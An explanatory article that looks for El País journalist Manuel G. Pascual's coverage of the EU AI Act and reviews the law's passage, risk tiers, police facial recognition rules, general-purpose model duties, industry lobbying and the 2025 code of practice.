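# Manuel G. Pascual's coverage of the EU AI Act in El País

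## Pascual, El País and how the AI Act became law

Manuel G. Pascual is a technology journalist at the Spanish daily El País. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, the EU's two legislative bodies adopted it in 2024, and its obligations have taken effect in stages since. It prohibits a few uses of AI, sets requirements for others according to the harm they could do, and places no requirements on most.

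An incomplete search under Pascual's name found no article by him on any stage of the Act's passage and no interview with its Spanish negotiator, though such articles may well exist.

Shortly before the proposal, in the spring of 2020, Pascual was *jefe de redacción*, roughly managing editor, of Retina, El País's technology magazine. The masthead of the May issue, El País Retina's *La pandemia que nos obligó a ser virtuales* (2020), lists him in that post under the magazine's director, Bernardo Marín García, and as one of the eight members of its editorial committee. The June masthead of El País Retina (2020) lists him in the same job.

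As managing editor, Pascual had a hand in what Retina covered, but its articles can't be treated as his own. Most of the May issue deals with the pandemic and the rush online, but a page by Sergio C. Fanjul includes a short item about "enchanted determinism". The researchers Campolo and Crawford coined the phrase for the habit of treating deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, as a kind of magic. They objected that this habit lets people wield power without answering for it when machines sort applicants for mortgages and credit. When the Commission proposed the AI Act eleven months later, it listed credit scoring as a high-risk use. The item doesn't show what Pascual thought of the idea, and the masthead carries the usual notice that the magazine doesn't necessarily share its contributors' opinions.

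Ayuso and Fernández de Lis (2023), not Pascual, wrote El País's report of 10 December 2023 on the political deal over the Act, so it can't be treated as part of his coverage. A Brazilian site republished the report in Portuguese.

### From proposal to political deal

For an EU law of this kind to pass, the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must agree on one text. The Commission drafts the proposal and takes part in their negotiations. It published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council settled its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

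OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council fixed its position, so the governments' text was essentially finished before most people had used a chatbot of that kind. Parliament had another six months to respond, and its version included duties for the makers of "foundation models", the large models that such chatbots run on.

The June vote gave Parliament's negotiators a mandate but did not pass the law. Five weeks later, the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank, published *Novedades en la tramitación del próximo Reglamento europeo de inteligencia artificial* (Barrio Andrés, 2023), which described Parliament as having introduced changes to a proposal. Its title still refers to the "next" regulation.

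They took that mandate into the trilogue, a closed negotiation among Parliament, the Council and the Commission to agree on one legal text. The EU treaties don't mention trilogues; the institutions developed them because passing drafts back and forth in public was slow. The negotiators usually work from a four-column table, with the Commission's draft, Parliament's version and the Council's version in three columns and the compromises in the fourth. Technical staff settle the easier lines beforehand and leave the contested ones to the politicians. Anything the politicians agree is provisional until Parliament and the Council have each approved it. Outsiders generally learn of the trade-offs afterwards, from participants with an interest in how the talks are reported.

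### Spain in the chair

The Council's presidency rotates among member states every six months. Spain held it from July to December 2023, taking over the file about two weeks after Parliament's vote. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence, led the negotiation for the Council.

As holder of the Council presidency, Spain negotiated the AI Act on behalf of all the member governments, so it couldn't concede a point that too many of them would later vote down. It still had real influence, because it chose the order of business and drafted the compromises. It also had a reason to want a deal for its own sake. Belgium would take over the presidency after 31 December and get the credit for any later deal, and the European elections of June 2024 left little room for delay.

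The last trilogue ended late on Friday 8 December 2023. Social Europe's *The AI Act*, a critical commentary subtitled "deregulation in disguise", counts 21 critical issues still open at the start and 36 hours to settle them. Common Dreams (2023), a progressive American news site, gives 37 hours. Either figure gives negotiators an average of about an hour and three quarters for each issue, including police use of facial recognition and the rules for general-purpose models. Staff had worked on many of these points for months, so the short time doesn't prove the result was careless, but it does make it hard to believe that everyone present knew precisely what they had accepted on every line.

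Social Europe conceded in a commentary that it was unclear what the negotiators had traded and that a full analysis would have to wait for the published text. Common Dreams reported that negotiators had finalised the Act's language that Friday, but drafting went on into the new year. Ayuso and Fernández de Lis were more careful, calling the agreement provisional and noting that the member states and Parliament still had to ratify it. They also reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had hailed a "historic moment" (translated).

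A reporter could therefore have tested a Spanish claim of success only in part that weekend. Anyone could confirm that there was a deal and that Spain had closed it before its term ran out, but whether it was a good deal depended on wording that the public didn't yet have. This did little to hold back praise. Two months after the deal, Martín and Romero (2024) reported in a trade magazine that the technology industry had reacted positively, though it was still waiting for approval of the definitive text. Privacy groups had been quicker to find fault. One advocate, also judging from an outline, told Common Dreams that the package on biometric surveillance was "at best lukewarm".

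Artigas came out of the negotiation as a leading Spanish authority on the law. An essayist in Letras Libres (2024), who disclaimed any expertise in AI, advised readers worried about regulation to listen to her because she had been in the "engine room" (translated) of the drafting. A 2024 issue of the *Revista de Privacidad y Derecho Digital*, a Spanish law journal, is largely about the Act and opens, after the director's letter, with her article on global governance. El Cronista's *Pedro Sánchez apuesta por una inteligencia artificial humanista que defienda los derechos* covers her meeting with Spain's prime minister, who received her as co-chair of the United Nations' advisory body on AI after she had left his government.

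None of this is improper. She knew the file better than almost anyone and was best able to explain the compromise, but she also had the most credit at stake. A journalist who interviewed her would have needed a second source from another side of the negotiations, such as a parliamentary negotiator or a diplomat from a government that disliked the outcome.

### Adoption, and what "approved" means

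The member states' ambassadors endorsed the finished text on 2 February 2024, by which time Belgium held the Council presidency. Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Compared with the June 2023 vote, support had grown by 24 votes and opposition by 18, while abstentions had fallen by almost half. The totals suggest that the compromise led some undecided members to vote for the Act and others to vote against it, but they can't show how any individual member's position changed. The Council approved the Act on 21 May. The EU published it in its Official Journal on 12 July, and it entered into force twenty days later, on 1 August 2024.

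So journalists had at least four occasions to write that Europe had its AI law, and experts also confused them. Pérez-Llorca's *La primera regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial ya está aquí* (2024), a law firm's briefing, dates the EU's adoption of the regulation to 13 March, before the Council had voted. The error did no harm, because the Council's approval was close to a formality. The difference between a deal and a law was larger in December 2023, when a reader who took "agreed" to mean "in force" would have been almost eight months early.

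Most of the Act's duties were set to start after it entered into force in August 2024. ESMARTCITY (2024) relayed the Commission's announcement that month, leading with trustworthy AI and safeguards for fundamental rights. Some of those safeguards do not yet apply. On 29 June 2026 the Council gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act to simplify parts of it and postpone its high-risk rules. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026 without those rules.

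### Reading for framing

Framing means the choices by which an article presents a matter: its headline and opening, its examples, the people it quotes and what it leaves out. In the absence of an article by Pascual, two Spanish headlines from the summer of 2026 illustrate the idea. Aquí Europa's *La UE aprueba definitivamente el paquete de simplificación de la normativa* (2026) presents the Omnibus as a simplification package and opens with the Council's aim of simplifying and streamlining the rules. A month later, *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (de la Serna, 2026) reported that the Act had arrived "with its main safeguards postponed" (translated). The summary beneath the headline refers to the people affected by mentioning AI tools used in employment and migration.

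Both headlines are accurate, but the first would make a reader think of paperwork and the second of a job applicant turned down by a machine. The first uses the vocabulary of the institution that passed the law, while the second compares the law with what the EU had earlier promised.

Editors often write the headlines, so a headline is better evidence about a newspaper than about the reporter. A reporter who quotes someone has chosen to hear them but doesn't necessarily agree with them. An omission counts against an article only if the missing fact was available on the day of publication. An article from April 2021 can't be faulted for not mentioning ChatGPT, nor can one from the weekend of the deal be faulted for not citing provisions of a law that nobody outside the negotiations had read.

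## Risk tiers and police facial recognition

The AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, so a company may sell the software and an employer may use it, provided both meet the Act's requirements. De la Serna reported that the EU has postponed the safeguards for employment tools, a group that includes this software. The search under Pascual's name also found nothing by him on the risk tiers, police facial recognition or the Act's later application.

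### How a use gets its tier

The Act mostly classifies AI by how it is used, so similar techniques can end up in different tiers. It imposes almost no duties for a model that ranks songs by a listener's taste, but many for one that ranks CVs.

A company selling CV-ranking software would first have to determine whether its product counts as AI. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that has learned from past hires which CVs to favour meets this requirement, but a filter that uses a human-written rule to reject everyone without a driving licence probably doesn't.

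The company would then check the eight prohibitions in Article 5 of the adopted text. The European Commission, in a question-and-answer page of August 2024, describes them as a very limited set of especially harmful uses, including social scoring and the mass collection of facial images from the internet to build databases. Ranking applicants isn't among the prohibitions, but a feature that reads candidates' emotions from their video interviews would be covered. The Act bans inferring emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend that ban to recruitment. The company would have to remove such a feature but could go on selling the rest of the product.

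An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it helps keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry explicitly includes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates.

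Some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk tier if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only convert CVs into a standard format. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring candidates on how well they are likely to do a job is profiling. The 2021 proposal had no such exemption, so an article from that year that treated every listed use as high-risk was correct then but would have been a simplification in 2024.

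Once the high-risk rules apply, the seller must manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works, build in logging and make it possible for a person to oversee it. For employment software, the seller itself must also assess whether the product meets these requirements, so the "high-risk" label doesn't mean that an official has examined it. The employer must assign competent people to supervise the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell both staff representatives and applicants that it is in use. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the software's role in the decision.

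The third tier consists of transparency duties. If the company adds a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, it must make clear that they are dealing with a machine. This duty applies in addition to the high-risk ones, so the usual picture of a pyramid with four separate layers is a little misleading. A spelling checker for the job advertisement would face almost no obligations.

The specialist press has confused these distinctions. The full headline of Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*, from January 2025, says a "ban on high-risk AI systems nears". As the article explains, the ban due that February covered prohibited uses, not high-risk systems such as CV-ranking software. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*, from May 2024, says the Commission will fine companies between 1.5 and 7 percent of global revenue. The upper figure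 is right for prohibited uses, but most other breaches carry up to 3 percent and supplying false information up to 1 percent. National authorities, rather than the Commission, impose most of the fines.

### Live facial recognition, from the proposal to Article 5

Real-time remote biometric identification means comparing people's biometric data with a database to recognise them at a distance as they pass. Typically, a camera films a station entrance, software turns each face into a numerical template and compares it with those on a watchlist, and an officer gets an alert when two templates are similar enough.

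The Commission's 2021 draft prohibited police from using real-time facial recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police could use it to look for specific victims of crime, including missing children, or to counter an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They could also use it to look for suspects in any of the 32 kinds of offence covered by the European arrest warrant, if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

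This clause could be accurately described as either a permission or a ban. Reuters' *Facial recognition should be banned, EU privacy watchdog says* (2021) reported that the draft would allow the technology in searches for missing children or criminals and in cases of terrorist attacks. The watchdog, the European Data Protection Supervisor, opposed these uses and called facial recognition a "deep and non-democratic intrusion" into private life. Josep Domingo-Ferrer, at a workshop of the Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT), presented the same clause as a ban that let police use the technology only where strictly necessary.

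The member states wanted to give their police more freedom to use facial recognition. The Council's position of December 2022 added threats to health and critical infrastructure to the exceptions, dropped the condition that a threat be imminent, and let each country add offences punishable by at least five years in prison.

In June 2023, by contrast, Parliament voted to delete every exception for live identification and to extend the ban beyond the police to anyone, including private companies. The extension mattered in Spain, where the data protection agency had fined the supermarket chain Mercadona in 2021 for scanning shoppers' faces to detect people with restraining orders. According to ESMARTCITY (2023), a Spanish trade site, members had voted to ban remote identification in public spaces "in real time or not" (translated). This slightly overstates the vote, because Parliament would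 still have let police search recorded footage with a judge's approval, for a serious crime that had already taken place.

The December 2023 deal restored the exceptions. A Spanish press report on the website of the law firm ECIJA (2023) calls police use a thorny issue and attributes the changes to the need to preserve police forces' ability to use AI. One change was an emergency procedure that lets police deploy a high-risk tool before it has passed its assessment.

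Under Article 5 as adopted, police may use live identification in public places only where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
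- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of offence, such as murder, rape, armed robbery and drug trafficking, where the maximum sentence is at least four years.

The final law halved the Commission's list of offences and raised the sentence threshold by a year. On this point, Parliament's negotiators got a narrower rule than the Commission had proposed, but a far wider one than Parliament had voted for.

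Parliament also made concessions on emotion recognition and predictive policing. It had wanted to ban emotion recognition by police and border guards, but the adopted ban covers only workplaces and schools. It had also wanted to ban predictive policing based on profiling, location or criminal record. The adopted text bans predicting that an individual will offend only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits, so it does not ban software that forecasts where crime will happen.

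A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each live use in advance and set limits on time, place and the people sought. In an urgent case, police may start first and apply within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Police can't make a decision that harms someone based only on a match, and they must report each use to the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act.

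The exceptions in Article 5 don't authorise live identification by themselves. Each country must first pass its own law allowing it, and may allow less than Article 5 does or nothing at all. A Spanish police force couldn't rely on the Act alone, so *Análisis jurídico del uso de la inteligencia artificial* (Jiménez López, Planchadell Gargallo and Villacampa Estiarte, 2026) examines police biometrics under both the Act and Spanish law.

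### Searching recorded footage

The Act's rule on recorded footage may well affect more investigations than its rule on live cameras, which drew most of the public argument. The Act treats searching stored footage as a high-risk use. Police need approval from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. They don't need it for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. That exemption seems to cover the most ordinary case, in which detectives have a still from a shop camera and want to identify the robber.

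The wording also changed after the deal. Parliament's press release of 9 December 2023 said police could search recordings only for people suspected or convicted of a "serious crime". The adopted provision refers to "a criminal offence", with no minimum sentence. Argia, a Basque weekly, reported on the Spanish presidency's draft of 22 December and quoted Svenja Hahn, a German MEP, who called a loophole that was not in the original agreement "an attack on civil rights". Argia linked her complaint to the exceptions for live surveillance, but negotiators had announced those on the night of the deal, so her complaint makes more sense if it was about recordings.

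Spain's police already have a system of this kind, ABIS, which compares images with a police database. The government explained its legal basis in a written answer published by the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of parliament. It described ABIS as an adaptation of an older police file, the fingerprint system SAID, to the 2021 law on police data. In effect, the government argued that permission to keep and compare fingerprints, suitably updated, extends to faces.

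Facial recognition differs from fingerprinting because a camera can record people's faces without their knowledge, while people leave fingerprints only on things they touch. *Facial Recognition as a Security Tool* (Ridaura Martínez, 2025) acknowledges the technology's security advantages but describes the challenges to fundamental rights as significant and complex.

### A ban or a permission

Amnesty International's adviser on AI, Mher Hakobyan, said the law "fails to take basic human rights principles on board". Biometric Update's *Rights groups criticize EU AI Act for inadequate protections against potential abuse* quotes the remark alongside other groups' complaints that the law is ineffective, undemocratic and imprecise. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights organisations, had campaigned against live and retrospective identification in public. Patrick Breyer, then a Pirate Party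 MEP from Germany, warned that the exceptions would open the way to biometric mass surveillance.

Their best argument starts from the fact that the system has to scan everyone in a crowd to find one person. A judge who approves a "targeted" search therefore approves processing the face of every passer-by. If 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and the software wrongly matches one in a thousand, officers will also have to deal with a hundred false alarms while they look for one suspect. And in a large city, police are nearly always looking for someone suspected of a listed offence, so an authority willing to approve a search would almost always have a reason to do so.

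The governments' case is easiest to accept for a kidnapped child or an attack expected within hours, when officers can't watch every camera and searching earlier recordings would be too late. It is weaker for the third exception. Drug trafficking is a serious crime, but it goes on all the time, so the argument from urgency doesn't obviously apply.

Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, a constitutional lawyer who has headed Spain's data protection agency since 2025, had argued in *Sistemas de inteligencia artificial con reconocimiento facial y datos biométricos* that it was better to regulate facial recognition well than to ban it badly. After the Act's adoption, he described most of the prohibitions in Article 5 as "no, but yes" (translated) in *¿Cuándo “no es no”?* (2025), because exceptions follow them.

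That phrase describes live facial recognition better than "banned" or "allowed". A full account includes the ban, its three exceptions, and the need for a judge's approval and a national law. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. The governments insisted on this exclusion, which an article covering only Article 5 would miss.

### What applies now

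The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, but nobody could impose fines under the Act for breaking them until its penalty rules took effect on 2 August 2025. In the meantime, people could still go to court over violations.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and policing, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the Annex III rules to 2 December 2027 and the product rules to 2 August 2028.

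For CV-ranking software the effect can last longer than sixteen months. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells its software in November 2027 can leave it in service without meeting the new requirements if it makes no such change. Until the rules start, a rejected applicant has to rely on older law, mainly the EU's limits on fully automated decisions and the rules against discrimination. Since 2021, Spanish works councils have also had a right to know how algorithms affect access to jobs.

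The delay also covers the approval rule for police searches of recorded footage, which is among the duties of those who use high-risk systems and will not apply until December 2027. The limits on live identification, set out in Article 5, already apply, so De la Serna's headline about postponed safeguards is fair only for recorded footage.

The argument for waiting was partly practical, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and partly economic. *Innovación y protección en la difícil senda regulatoria de la IA* (Alameda Castillo, 2026), a commentary on a Spanish labour-law site, opens with the European economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, saying that the EU doesn't want to fall behind in using AI. Worry about competitiveness could justify another delay even after the standards arrive.

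### Spain's enforcement bill

The Spanish government approved the statutes of AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, in August 2023, before the Act was final. But an agency needs a national law that sets out which breaches it can punish and how. The Act required member states to have their penalties ready by August 2025.

The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) presented a draft in March 2025 and said the text would follow the urgent procedure, return to the cabinet for final approval and then go to parliament. The draft gave AESIA the general role and left biometric systems and border control to the data protection agency.

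The cabinet sent the bill to parliament in May 2026, nine months after the Act's deadline. The urgent procedure had taken fourteen months. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) said that the bill named the supervisory bodies, set the penalties and required human supervision where a system could affect fundamental rights. The bill had also gained provisions to encourage the central government to use AI.

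In October 2026 the government called an early general election for 29 November. Bills still before the Spanish parliament lapse when it dissolves, so the next government will have to send the enforcement bill again unless both chambers had passed it in the few months since May, which included the summer recess. It is unclear whether they had. On 8 October the digital minister, Óscar López, described Spain as a pioneer in regulating AI, and Europa Press' *El Gobierno espera aprobar "en breve" y antes del 29N* (2026) reported that the government expected to approve a decree on data centres before the election. The cabinet can adopt such a decree on its own, but the enforcement bill needs a vote in parliament.

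## Generative AI and industry lobbying

A company selling CV-ranking software can pay for access to a model like those behind ChatGPT and write instructions for scoring applicants, instead of training its own AI. The same model will write a sonnet or plan a holiday if given other instructions. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by its intended purpose, but a model like this has no particular purpose.

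Both simple fixes had a serious drawback. If all the duties fell on the company selling the CV software, it would be responsible for training data it had never seen. If every such model counted as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, its maker would have to meet the hiring requirements even for customers who only used it to write poetry.

The member states had seen part of the problem before ChatGPT came out. The Council's December 2022 text would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes, but it left the details for the Commission to settle later. The number of ChatGPT users then made the question urgent. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators and cites an estimate of 100 million monthly users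 by January 2023, two months after its release.

### Parliament's rules for foundation models

Parliament responded in June 2023 by attaching duties to foundation models themselves, regardless of how customers used them. Makers of these models would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. CASADOMO (2023), a Spanish trade site, reported that they would also have to register their models in an EU database before selling them in Europe.

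Generative systems, which produce text or images, got extra duties. Among the main changes, Barrio Andrés lists a requirement to disclose that content was machine-generated. Perrigo (2023) reports in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, an investigation for TIME, that makers would also have to prevent their systems from generating illegal material and disclose their use of copyrighted works in training. The copyright duty was unusual in a law about safety and rights because it mainly helps people who may never use the system, such as a novelist whose books are in the training data.

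### Two levels of duties

The December 2023 deal kept the idea of regulating models but split them into two levels. Ayuso and Fernández de Lis explained that all general-purpose models would face transparency requirements, while "powerful" ones with a systemic impact on the EU market would face stricter rules. They added that the criteria for distinguishing the two levels were still to come.

Under the adopted law, the maker of any general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. The CV-software company still has to meet the high-risk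 requirements for its own product, but it is now entitled to some of the information it needs.

Systemic risk roughly means large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause through their abilities or reach. The makers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. Ayuso and Fernández de Lis listed energy reporting among these extra duties, but the adopted text puts energy use in the ordinary technical documentation.

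The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common estimate of that number multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the tokens (fragments of text) in its training, and then by six. GPT-3, the 2020 precursor of ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to 3.6 × 10^25, well over the threshold.

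A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. Counting operations is attractive because a developer can do it before training starts. But the count measures the computation used in training and only indirectly indicates danger. As training methods improve, newer models can do more with fewer operations, so the threshold will miss some capable models unless the Commission keeps adjusting it.

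### Pascual's part in the coverage

A search found nothing by Pascual on foundation models, company lobbying or the later code of practice. The search didn't reach any pages on El País's own site, though, so he may have covered these topics.

He did contribute to Ayuso and Fernández de Lis's report on the December deal, which credits him at the end of a paragraph on gaps in the biometric rules. According to that paragraph, the deal would ban emotion recognition at work and in education but allow it, with restrictions, in policing and immigration, and the ban on scraping biometric data covered only faces, so it would not apply to systems that identify people by the way they walk.

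Both observations were specific and, though published within two days of the deal, held up in the adopted text. The gap on gait is narrower than it may sound, because the Act's limits on live identification apply to any biometric data, including the way a person walks.

Some of his other work touches on regulation. The CILAC Forum, a science forum linked to UNESCO's Montevideo office, lists four articles under the byline Manu González Pascual. One, from April 2023, is an interview with Gabriela Ramos, a senior UNESCO official. Ramos argued that technology should have to pass quality standards before sale, as medicines do. This is close to the Act's approach to high-risk systems, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot because regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions, and a general-purpose model has no such list of uses.

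Another of the four covers three experts who left the Spanish government's AI advisory council in protest at a scientific agreement with the United Arab Emirates. In an interview with the philosopher Adela Cortina, Pascual (2024) described AI as the technology that had monopolised the world's attention since ChatGPT appeared. His paragraph on biometrics deals with surveillance that was already possible, but this is too little evidence to tell whether he gave present harms, such as bias or disinformation, more weight than a possible loss of control over AI.

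### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI began lobbying over the Act before ChatGPT existed. Perrigo obtained Commission records showing that three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels in June 2022. The employees were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees didn't say what good regulation would look like.

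OpenAI gave a fuller answer that September in a seven-page white paper for the Commission and the Council. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it argued, but it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their output could pass for human work, and said that labelling the output would be enough. It also wanted exemptions for minor uses in sensitive fields, such as drafting a job description or proposing exam questions for a teacher to check.

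Some of this is reasonable. A tool that drafts a job advertisement doesn't decide who gets the job, and a rule covering all convincing text would have covered most chatbots regardless of what people did with them. OpenAI's description of its own precautions is less convincing as an argument for lighter rules. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now summarised it as "trust us to self-regulate". A law requiring precautions a company already takes should add little to its burden, and would also bind competitors that don't take them.

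Parliament's version left out the amendment that OpenAI disliked and didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. Perrigo also thought the lobbying appeared to have succeeded, though he calls Parliament's text "final" when negotiations with the governments were still ahead. The documents show what OpenAI requested and when, but they can't show that its request caused this outcome, because Google and Microsoft had been pressing for similar changes and some legislators may have found the argument persuasive anyway.

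The story's main charge was that OpenAI behaved differently in public and in private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, toured world capitals in the spring of 2023, calling for global regulation. In May he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, then withdrew the warning. A company can want regulation in general and still object to a particular clause, but someone who had heard only the speeches would have had a poor idea of what OpenAI was asking for.

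### Three governments and a code of conduct

In November 2023, weeks before the last trilogue, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, which are fact sheets on a model's abilities and limits. They would face no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them later if developers broke the code.

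The governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, which was the principle behind the Commission's original draft. They also had companies to protect, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were trying to catch up with much larger American rivals. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Fixed compliance costs burden small companies more, but a developer that can pay for 10^25 operations isn't a small business in the usual sense. Many of Europe's smaller AI companies build on other developers' models and would gain from rules that made those developers share information.

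Spanish lawyers noticed the dispute. One, quoted on ECIJA's site, said that some countries had been reluctant to control generative models but thought it reasonable to require transparency and human control. El País's report on the deal doesn't mention the three governments' paper, but it includes industry's arguments. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, talks of avoiding an "excessive burden" (translated) on companies, and IBM executive Christina Montgomery asks for a law that protects society while promoting innovation. The critics quoted in the article discuss surveillance and gaps in the prohibitions, so nobody there answers the companies on models.

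Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels lobby watchdog, thought the companies had far too much access. By its counts, the large majority of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Its researcher Vranken, in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, called for restrictions like those that eventually kept tobacco companies away from public-health officials. Meeting counts are good evidence of whom officials heard, but weaker evidence of what they then did. The three governments also failed to achieve their main aim, since the final law includes binding duties for models.

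The companies kept spending on lobbying after the Act passed. According to *Innovation or irrelevance*, a critical study by the Dutch research group SOMO, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. That figure covers every digital law, so the AI Act's share is unclear. In January 2026 the Observatory and the German group LobbyControl attributed the Digital Omnibus largely to such lobbying. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published their analysis alongside company responses.

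### Whether a code can bind

The usual reply to the three governments was that nobody can enforce a voluntary code, since a company can refuse to sign it, or sign and do little. *La construcción del dilema entre innovación-regulación* (2025), an article in a Spanish law journal, goes further and criticises co-regulation, in which public authorities and companies make rules together. It argues that the industry's messaging partly created the supposed need to balance innovation against regulation, and that co-regulation favours the industry because companies bring the most money and expertise to the process.

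The Act combines binding duties for models with a voluntary code of practice, which gives companies one way to show that they comply. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the code, and nearly 1,000 interested parties took part, according to the European Commission. Jackson (2025) reported in *Europe's New AI Rulebook* that the code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

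Meta had rejected the code long before it was finished. In February 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called it "unworkable and infeasible" and said it would create unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models (Agence Europe, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*, 2025). In July he confirmed that Meta wouldn't sign, saying in a statement that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

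The early signatories included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and IBM. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, which makes it harder to argue that European developers couldn't operate under such rules. Signing doesn't show what compliance costs them, however. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

France, Germany and Italy proposed a scheme under which, at least in its first years, regulators could not have penalised a company for breaking the code. Under the Act, Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories and must show by other means that it meets them. Press accounts can blur this distinction. Delegación de Euskadi para la Unión Europea's *Presentado el código de buenas prácticas con respecto a la inteligencia artificial* (2025), a note from the Basque government's Brussels office, describes the code as applicable since 2 August 2025, when the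 Act's own duties for new models took effect for signatories and everyone else.

For the first year, the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking the rules for AI models. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing them. From then, its AI Office can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

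*La inteligencia artificial será regulada en la Unión Europea* (2026), a report in the Ecuadorian newspaper Expreso based partly on the Spanish news agency EFE, said the law had just entered into force, though it had done so two years earlier. The report gave the maximum fine as $40.2 million, which is close to the €35 million set for prohibited uses but too low for the largest companies, which would pay a percentage of revenue instead. A model maker with €100 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of €3 billion. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.
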